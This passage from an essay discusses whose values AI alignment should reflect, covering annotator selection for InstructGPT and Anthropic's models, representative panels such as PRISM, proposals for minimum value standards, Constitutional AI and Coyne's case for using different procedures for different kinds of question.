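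OpenAI took the first approach with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Its researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences" and favoured annotators who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. If the purpose is to match the researchers' preferences, an unrepresentative panel isn't a fault. Anthropic let its annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, which Coyne reads as seeking evidence.

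The right weights also depend on the purpose. To estimate what a country thinks, a developer should weight each group by its share of the population. To find out whom an answer might harm, a developer may need to include many more people from a small minority than its population share would provide, because outsiders often can't foresee the harm.

The strongest argument for proportional representation is that it could help give annotators authority, but authority is also the hardest goal to achieve. Coyne thinks annotators can have it only if they are a random or representative sample and the developer has agreed to be bound by their decisions. Forum voters meet neither condition. PRISM's participants don't meet the second, as Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't give participants any power over the models companies release. Coyne thinks a company that says "the public decided"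 while keeping control of the result is shifting responsibility for its own choices.

Representation can also produce answers that most people would now reject. Kirk and colleagues imagine asking a representative sample of Victorian Britain how a model should treat gay people. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues propose replacing preferences with standards suited to an AI's role, like those of a profession, which everyone affected would negotiate. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) objects that such a negotiation could endorse harmful values if enough of the parties hold them. It calls for a fixed minimum standard first, with representation only above that minimum.

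The problem with a floor is that someone has to decide what it includes. Chinese exam officials would presumably say that their answer keys already express their country's aspirations, and a critic in Taiwan would disagree. Experts have a better claim to decide factual questions, such as whether an enzyme dissolves raspberry pulp, than moral ones, such as what a son owes his father, where they have no special knowledge.

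Written principles at least let people see what they are arguing about. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a language model judges answers against a list of principles. Anthropic originally chose the principles, and how each one applies in a particular case still depends on the judging model. A later version, Collective Constitutional AI, lets an outside group choose the principles. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found only one such attempt, and all its participants were American.

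Coyne proposes using different procedures for different kinds of questions. An answer key can settle the boat calculation from the civil service exam, people exposed to a harm can help identify it, and a representative panel can decide public policy. For the son with a job abroad, a developer might have the model set out both sides and leave the decision to him. That choice is contested too, because some PRISM participants wanted an AI to take a strong stance in heated debates and others wanted it to stay neutral.
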